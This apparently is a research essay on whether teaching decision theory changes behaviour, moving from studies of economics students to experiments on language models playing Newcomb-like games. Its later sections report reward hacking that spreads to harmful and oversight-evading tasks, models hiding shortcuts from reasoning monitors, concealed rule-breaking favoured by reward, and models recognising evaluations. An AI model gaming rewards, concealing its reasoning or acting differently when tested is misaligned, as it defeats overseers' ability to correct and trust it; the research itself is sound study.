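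Whether it would do so depends on why they cooperated before. Let a be the probability that the partner cooperates given that the player does, and b the probability that the partner cooperates given that the player defects. On the evidential calculation, cooperating is worth 2 × a dollars and defecting 1 + 2 × b, so cooperation is better only when

a − b > 0.5.

For noncausal evidence to favor cooperating, the two players' choices must match more than 75% of the time, assuming a match is equally likely whichever choice a player makes. That rate is plausible for psychological twins but a lot to expect of students who have just met. Most of the cooperation in the experiment probably had some other source, and learning to ignore noncausal evidence would not remove it.

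Answers to another of Frank and colleagues' questions support this. The researchers asked students what they would do if they knew for certain that their partner was going to cooperate. Of 31 students in an economics course, 58% said they would defect, compared with 34% of students from outside economics. Causal and evidential decision theory agree that a player who wants only money should defect here, because the partner's choice is already known and the player's own choice gives no further evidence about it. The question resembles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player sees that the opaque box is full before choosing.

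The gap between the two groups on this question was 24 points, nearly the same as the 24.5-point gap in the games without promises. The students and conditions were different, so the match may be a coincidence. Even so, the economics students' behavior can be explained without reference to how they treat evidence. They may have cared less about their partner or about fairness, or thought the aim of the game was to win as much as possible.

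The comparison with Newcomb's problem fails in two ways. First, a cooperator gives up $1 so that another person gets $2, while a one-boxer who leaves $1,000 behind helps nobody. Generosity, fairness and loyalty to a promise can all produce cooperation, and an economics course might weaken any of them without changing a student's view of Newcomb's problem. Second, cooperation depends on what students expect their partner to do. When asked about a partner who was sure to defect, 30 of the 31 economics students and 36 of the 41 others said they would defect too. A course that made students more cynical would therefore lower cooperation even if it taught no dominance reasoning.

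### Selection or training in economics

Frank and colleagues had evidence that training caused some of the difference between economics majors and other students. In the games without promises, the defection rate among students outside economics was 53.7% in the first two years of college and 40.2% in the last two. Among economics majors it was 73.7% and 70.0%. They concluded that economics might be holding back a general trend towards cooperation. However, the older and younger students were different people, and those who disliked economics may have left the major.

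They also asked students at the start and end of a semester how likely they would be to report a billing error or return a lost envelope containing $100. Shifts toward less honest answers were most common in a microeconomics class that stressed the prisoner's dilemma, less common in one that didn't, and least common in an astronomy class. But the questions were hypothetical, and the answers can't show whether students had become more selfish or just more willing to admit selfishness.

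Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, therefore tested the lost-envelope question with real envelopes. They left 64 unsealed, stamped envelopes, each holding $10 in cash, in classrooms at George Washington University before advanced classes began. Students returned 18 of the 32 envelopes left before economics classes (56%) and 10 of the 32 left before other classes (31%). With samples this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 48 percentage points. Because each class was visited only once, the gap could also reflect the kind of student who chooses economics rather than the training. But it is in the opposite direction to the gap in the games, where economics students cooperated less.

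The same researchers repeated the honesty questions in introductory classes. Biology and psychology students estimated, on average, a 63% to 72% chance that they would return a stranger's $100, about double the rate at which students outside economics had returned the envelopes. Economics students estimated 61% to 68%, much closer to the 56% of envelopes that other economics students had returned. The students and the sum were different, and some envelopes may have gone unnoticed, but surveys alone would have wrongly ranked economics students as slightly less honest than the others.

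In their reply, *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?* (1996), Frank, Gilovich and Regan conceded that the field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous. They relied instead on the argument that economics encourages the view that people are selfish, that people who hold this view expect others to defect, and that people who expect defection defect themselves.

*Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) describes a later, more direct test. It followed 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, some taking intermediate microeconomics and the rest a nutrition course. At the start and end of the semester, all of them played games for real money and guessed how others would play. The economics students were slightly less generous at the start, but they changed no more over the semester than the nutrition students did. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues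 also found no discernible effect on students' beliefs about other people's selfishness, the first step in Frank and colleagues' explanation. One semester may be too short for an effect to appear, and a study of this size could miss a small one.

Records of students' donations also suggest that economics students give less mainly because of who chooses the subject. Quartz reports a study of more than 28,000 students in Switzerland, in which 62% of economics students gave at least once to a fund for students in need, compared with 69% of others. Before their first lectures, the figures were already 71% and 75%.

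Other studies do find that students change. Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, followed more than 900 business and economics students and found that they became less prosocial than a comparison group, especially the younger ones. Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025), in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, compared 218 business and social work students in Berlin, some in their first term and some in their last. In games where a player divides money with a stranger, first-term business students were about twice as likely as first-term social work students to keep everything, and final-term business students about three times as likely. Petersen and colleagues conclude that selection and training contribute about equally. But their first-term and final-term students were different people, and the two business groups did not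 differ in their broader values.

Lotteries most clearly separate the effect of teaching from the effect of who chooses a subject. Swedish universities use them to choose between applicants with identical grades. *The Cascade Identity* (Bengtsson and Engström, 2026) used admissions from 2008 to 2021 to estimate how a field of study affects charitable giving. Entering business or social science had close to zero effect on applicants' own giving, compared with the programs they would otherwise have attended. Entering teaching, medicine, health or the sciences raised the proportion who gave by 4 to 7 percentage points. Petersen and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Chen and others, which compared Chinese students just above and below admission cutoffs and found no effect of studying economics on how they played similar games.

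The studies with the strongest designs find that studying economics has little effect on conduct, while the evidence for a larger effect comes mostly from comparisons of different students or from measures of values. Opinions seem easier to change. Marginal Revolution's *Does studying economics and business make students more conservative?* (2025) quotes a study of about 300,000 American students which found that studying economics and business moved students' political attitudes to the right, compared with studying natural science.

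### Teaching people to ignore sunk costs

"Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life", a 1990 paper by Richard Larrick, James Morgan and Richard Nisbett, covers material closer to what decision theory teaches than generosity is. It deals with rules such as ignoring sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered, when deciding what to do next. By this rule, someone who has paid for a dull film should leave if they would enjoy the rest of the evening more elsewhere.

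Larrick and colleagues found that people with training in economics were more likely to reason by these rules. A short training session also had an effect, which was still present some weeks later when the researchers questioned people in what seemed to be an unrelated survey. Selection can't easily explain that result, because the experimenters provided the training. But the evidence about everyday choices came from people's own reports, and people who have just learned that it is foolish to sit through a bad film may be more likely to remember walking out of one.

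The sunk-cost rule resembles the two-boxer's argument, since in both, people disregard something their choice can no longer change. But causal and evidential decision theory agree about sunk costs, because leaving the cinema early isn't evidence of having paid less for the ticket. A student could therefore always follow the sunk-cost rule without favouring either answer to Newcomb's problem.

### How much carries over to the boxes

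The clearest change in conduct followed a lesson about one particular act, which students could repeat or avoid at almost every meal. Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that people are more likely to use what they learned in class when they can easily see how it applies. Economics lessons, which describe in general terms how people choose, mostly did not change conduct. Even a narrow lesson may not change conduct, as the documentary and the pamphlets show.

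A student who has taken a course in decision theory would recognize Newcomb's problem at once and remember the answer, so in that respect acting on the lesson should be easier than applying economics to a lost envelope. But the student has no daily practice at two-boxing, has no friends who do it, and has never seen what it pays. Everyday choices with the same structure, like the job interview in Naito and Shirado's third study, are much harder to recognize, so a trained student might take both boxes in a laboratory but behave like everyone else outside it.

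The meat studies also suggest how large an effect to look for. In the first, the class produced a 14-point difference in opinion but only a 7-point fall in purchases. If decision theory worked the same way, a course that raised the share of students calling two-boxing rational by 13 points would raise two-boxing when money is at stake by about 6.5 points. Detecting a rise from 57% to 63.5% would take nearly 900 students in each group, more than four times the 210 needed for a rise to 70%.

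## What the human case suggests about fine-tuning a model's decision theory

Few universities could recruit nearly 900 students for each group, but researchers could run a comparable study on a language model, such as the ones behind Claude and ChatGPT. They would fine-tune some copies of the model on decision theory, training them further on chosen texts or rewards, and leave the others unchanged.

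There has been little research so far on fine-tuning a model's decision theory. In one experiment, researchers used rewards to train a model on a game with the same structure as Newcomb's problem, then asked it about decision theory. Nobody appears to have published an experiment equivalent to a course, where researchers train a model on the arguments for one theory, then test it on unseen cases and in actual play.

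### How far the parallel goes

| People | Language models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a course | Fine-tuning on written arguments | The model has usually met the arguments already, in its original training text |
| Learning from what choices pay | Fine-tuning by reward | Reward alters the model without leaving it any memory of the plays |
| Answering a survey | Answering a benchmark question | Researchers can put the same question to the same model 1,000 times, each time afresh |
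| Choosing with money at stake | Acting in a played game | The model can't spend what it wins |

Hardly any student of decision theory has faced Newcomb's problem, because nobody has built the predictor. In reward training, by contrast, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A model trained this way is more like Elga's cats, which touch an outlet once and then stay away, than like his students.

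The parallel is weakest in the last row. If nothing depends on the points, a model's move in a game is much like an answer to a hypothetical question. During reward training, however, the points determine how the model changes, so its moves are about as close as a model comes to making choices with real consequences.

### Competence and attitude

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and three coauthors published a set of questions, now called DTBench, about Newcomb-like problems, in which a decision carries information about what similar agents do, such as copies of the decision-maker. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the set has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test competence and have correct answers. Random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 have no correct answer and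 measure attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing.

The PhilPapers surveys had no competence questions, so they couldn't show whether decision theorists favor two boxes because they understand the case better. With DTBench, researchers can check whether a model whose attitude changes also gets better or worse at working out what each theory recommends.

According to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, the 2024 paper found that models were more likely to one-box if they had higher competence scores or did better on general tests of ability. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic later found the same trend in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. This is the opposite of the trend among philosophers, for whom expertise is associated with two-boxing.

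That contrast makes it harder to settle Newcomb's problem by asking what the most competent reasoners choose. But the trend among models has the same weakness as the comparison between undergraduates and professors, because the models differ in much besides skill. Commenters on *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one boxing*, a post from June 2025, suggested that the models' training text might explain why they endorse one-boxing. If so, the models resemble the readers of Less Wrong, who mostly encountered the problem through arguments for taking one box.

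Every model in that 2025 test chose one box. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, from early 2026, found that all seven leading models it tested did the same, and that they were willing to smoke in the case where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Functional decision theory recommends both answers, though an evidentialist who accepts the tickle defense can give them too. Seven models also provide much less independent evidence than seven people would. David Freeborn gave a range of models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey and found that they often agree with each other even where philosophers don't, according to Northeastern University's *What philosophical views do AIs take*.

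Attitude scores also need careful reading. Cooper reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with evidential decision theory and found sixteen that were "confounded", meaning that a model could give the causal answer without favoring causal decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will make another AI behave more causally than evidentially, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the causal answer but may only reflect a view about an assistant's duties to programmers.

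That left 17 questions, and on 13 of them evidential and functional decision theory agree. One of the 13 has the same structure as the smoking case but a different story, and on it Opus 4.7 picked the equivalent of not smoking. A single question can't show much, but we would expect this result if a model had learned the accepted answer to a famous puzzle without learning the rule behind it, as the Warsaw philosophy students seem to have done with Gettier cases. The 2025 post proposed a suitable check, which is to put Newcomb-like problems in less familiar language and see whether the models still reason the same way.

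### What models do in a played game

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma once against another AI agent. They told each model how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and repeated every decision ten times. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time.

Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. An evidential reasoner who took the score as the chance of a matching choice would also switch between 0% and 100%, at a point that depends on the payoffs. In the game Frank and colleagues used with students, that point was 75%.

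The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score, and its written reasoning tended to follow the causal argument that the other player was a separate decision-maker it could not control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its plays at 80% similarity but never at higher scores. GPT-4o switched between cooperating and defecting throughout.

The most common justification in the models' reasoning was getting the most points for oneself, and concern for the other player's winnings was mostly absent. This removes one of the main difficulties with the student experiments, where generosity could explain much of the cooperation. Reasoning about what identical thinkers would do became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases.

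But the models didn't track evidence very carefully. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when the instructions said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity, a framing effect like the one Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers. A model can therefore cooperate for what look like evidential reasons without consistently weighing evidence.

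### An experiment that trained a model to defect

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports the only experiment so far that combines training on a game with questions the training didn't cover. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, the technical name for training by reward. The model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It played against copies of itself, and the payoffs were those of Arbital's prisoner's dilemma with one point taken off each:

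| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Model defects | 2 | 0 |

The game was presented as 32 stories. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to keep or cut their prices. The model is one stallholder, and another instance of the same model, reading the same sheet, is the other.

At each step the researchers sampled 16 attempts at a story and scored each attempt by its average result against the other 15. The training then reinforced attempts that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose that eight attempts cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors:

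- Cooperating: (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) ÷ 15 ≈ −0.07
- Defecting: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 1.07

The group's average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. The gap between the two scores is the same for any mixture, so training keeps favouring defection as long as a group contains both cooperation and defection. As defection becomes more common, the model's points per game fall from 1 when every attempt cooperates to 0 when every attempt defects.

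After 70 steps of training, Kimi named causal decision theory as the correct theory 3.4 times as often as before, in 1,000 samples. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and two changed the other way. The change in its competence score was small enough to be hard to distinguish from noise. In the terms we would use for a student, the training changed Kimi's verdicts without noticeably changing its understanding of the theories.

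The change was partial and depended on the wording of the question. In DTBench, the model reads that Less Wrong readers favored one-boxing by about nine to one, and is then asked which theory it agrees with more. Kimi chose the causal theory 11.8% of the time before training and 25.4% afterward. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, it answered "yes" 0 times out of 20 before training and 18 times out of 20 afterward. But when asked whether Less Wrong recommends irrational behavior in the same game, it never answered "yes", even after training. Less Wrong's usual advice is to cooperate, so Kimi's answers after training were inconsistent. Mentioning the forum seems to have brought back its earlier view.

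It is also unclear whether Kimi learned causal decision theory as a rule. More than one commenter thought that functional decision theory would also recommend defecting under this scoring, which rates each attempt only relative to its group. One of them, who generally prefers functional decision theory, added that people probably associate causal decision theory with moves described as defection, which would help explain why Kimi moved towards causal decision theory. If so, Kimi learned to associate defecting with the name "causal decision theory", much as a student might remember that decision theorists take both boxes.

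The researchers designed the game to make any effect easy to observe, and they don't expect developers to train released models on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. They present the result as showing that the effect is possible. The training also worked in the opposite direction from a course in decision theory, because it rewarded conduct and the change in the model's statements followed.

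### Why reward need not teach the theory a developer names

James Bell and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect this in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They studied agents that learn to estimate the reward from each action and come to favor the action with the highest estimate. They proved that such an agent can't settle on a policy unless it is "ratifiable", meaning that every action the policy chooses is the best one available given that the agent follows that policy. Richard Jeffrey once added a similar condition to evidential decision theory to make it recommend taking both boxes.

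Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because if the agent always takes one box, the predictor always fills it, and taking both would then pay $1,000 more. In some environments no optimal policy is ratifiable, so the agent can't settle on an optimal policy however long it trains. In others it never settles on any policy.

To see how this happens, suppose the predictor knows the probability p that the model takes one box, but can't foresee each attempt, and fills the opaque box with probability p. As in the two-boxer's own calculation, two-boxing attempts earn $1,000 more on average than one-boxing attempts at every value of p, so reward training makes them more common and p falls. Across all attempts, the model earns an average of p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $900,100 when p is 0.9 but only $1,000 when p reaches zero. A commenter on the Kimi experiment gave a similar calculation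 and concluded that the standard training methods, including the one used on Kimi, converge on two-boxing. Nobody has yet reported training a language model this way with Newcomb's boxes.

The predictor here can be right most of the time even though no single choice is evidence about what is in the box. At p = 0.9, a predictor that runs the model once and copies its choice is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but the box is full in 90% of attempts whether the model one-boxes or two-boxes. Commenters disagreed about what to call the result. One thought the training method follows evidential decision theory and two-boxes only because p is already known, as in the tickle defense. Others called it causal. Both descriptions predict the same behavior, so observing that behavior can't show which is right.

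Other ways of assigning reward can instead favor one-boxing. If each attempt comes from a slightly altered copy of the model, the copies differ in p. One-boxing attempts then tend to come from copies whose boxes are fuller, so selecting the highest earners could favor one-boxing. Another commenter described a model rewarded according to how well an AI evaluator expects it to do. If the evaluator expects any player who takes one box to do very well, the model will learn to take one box.

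A third possibility is to reward two copies for their combined score. In Kimi's game, the pair earns 2 points if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does, so cooperating always adds a point. Some commenters thought that companies would train models this way for commercial reasons and so move them towards evidential or functional decision theory. That doesn't follow directly, because team rewards change the players' goal, and a causal decision theorist who wants the highest total would also cooperate.

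A developer who wants a model to follow a particular decision theory therefore has to consider how the training assigns credit as well as what the training texts recommend. If a model studied evidential arguments but then trained for much longer on tasks that reward each copy separately, Bell and colleagues' result gives a reason to expect it to move towards two-boxing in similar situations. Released models have nevertheless been moving towards evidential answers on DTBench. One of the benchmark's developers took this as a sign that AI companies aren't yet doing much of this kind of training.

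### Whether fine-tuning changes conduct or only words

The nearest evidence comes from research on "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developers didn't intend, such as passing a test of its code without solving the problem. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models on examples of reward hacking in tasks where it does little harm raised the rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where it does serious harm. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23% to 50% on tasks where hacking required evading oversight.

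Fine-tuning on examples can thus change what a model does in new cases much more than the class on meat changed what students bought. But all the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, and the examples showed the behavior itself. A document that argues for causal decision theory instead gives reasons for a choice, and a model might learn to repeat the reasons without making the choice.

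*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* comes closer to the document case. Its researchers told models about reward hacking through prompts or specially written documents, then trained them by reward. The models consistently learned to hack, but wider misconduct appeared only in some tests. When the training penalized drifting from the original model, the models hacked but wrote reasoning in which they appeared to be solving the problem properly. Because reward training followed the documents, the experiment can't isolate the documents' effect. But it shows that training can change a model's conduct while the model's written account of what it is doing still looks proper.

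Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported a clear example from Google. In one training run, a penalty meant for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and separate from any released model, and signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. If shortcuts grew at the same rate, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with the unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and the openly mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, open discussion stayed roughly constant,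 which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

If a developer penalized causal reasoning, the model might likewise stop mentioning that the boxes are already filled but still take both. Someone reading its reasoning would conclude that the training had worked. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) cautions against treating written reasoning as a faithful record of how a model reached its answer.

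Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that reward training can produce such gaps without any accident. If breaking a rule helps a model finish its task and a monitor catches only some violations, training favors breaking the rule whenever the extra reward exceeds the average penalty. For example, a 10-point penalty with a 5% chance of detection averages half a point per violation, so training favors any violation that gains more than that. The model could still explain the rule correctly when asked, and could learn to follow it only in settings that resemble safety training. This is an argument from incentives, but the possible gap it describes between exam answers and conduct is wider than any found in the studies of ethics students.

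### What experiments on models can and can't remove

Experiments on models avoid the main problem with the surveys of philosophers, which is that people who already find two-boxing natural may be more likely to take up decision theory and stay with it. Copies of a model are identical until training begins, and researchers decide what each copy is trained on. They can give one copy the causal arguments, another the evidential ones and a third unrelated text of the same length. They can also teach the appletini case before Newcomb's problem in one copy and after it in another. Finally, they can ask a model which choice is rational in a new conversation, where it has no memory of its earlier answer, whereas a person who has just chosen both boxes may feel pressure to call that choice rational.

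Researchers can also predict a model's choice by running it many times on the same instructions, then fill the opaque box according to how often it took one box. Combined with the test for a changed disposition that would suit students, this would show whether training on arguments had changed the model's choices in the game as well as its answers to questions about it.

A thousand answers from one trained copy of a model, like a thousand answers from one student, give a precise measure of only that individual. Another copy with the same training might have turned out differently, so a study needs several training runs for each theory. Each copy also starts with information from earlier training, which can include polls on Newcomb's problem. One answer from a version of Kimi included the fact that two-boxing is more common among philosophers than among non-experts, followed by a suggestion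 that social influence might explain Less Wrong's preference for one box. If a model's training data included the polls, its answers can follow them, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of information about who accepts it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to deal with. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model in that position may do what it expects the testers to want. Its move in a game would then be no better evidence of its disposition than a survey answer.

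Newcomb-like games are especially easy to recognize. Even when the game was presented as the story about market stalls, Kimi identified it as a prisoner's dilemma and mentioned Newcomb's problem in its reasoning at the first step of training. It also wrote that many similar puzzles "are designed to elicit this cooperation when the opponent is a copy", and it cooperated.

Random assignment doesn't solve this, because training on decision theory could itself make a model quicker to spot a test. Discarding the runs in which the model suspects a test wouldn't help much either. At the rate in AISI's test, only four runs in a hundred would remain, and they might differ from the others in more than suspicion, which would bring back a selection effect. AISI also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. It would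 be better to hide the choice inside ordinary work. For example, two copies of a model could each decide whether to give up some computing time that would help the other copy more, with nothing in their instructions that looks like a puzzle.
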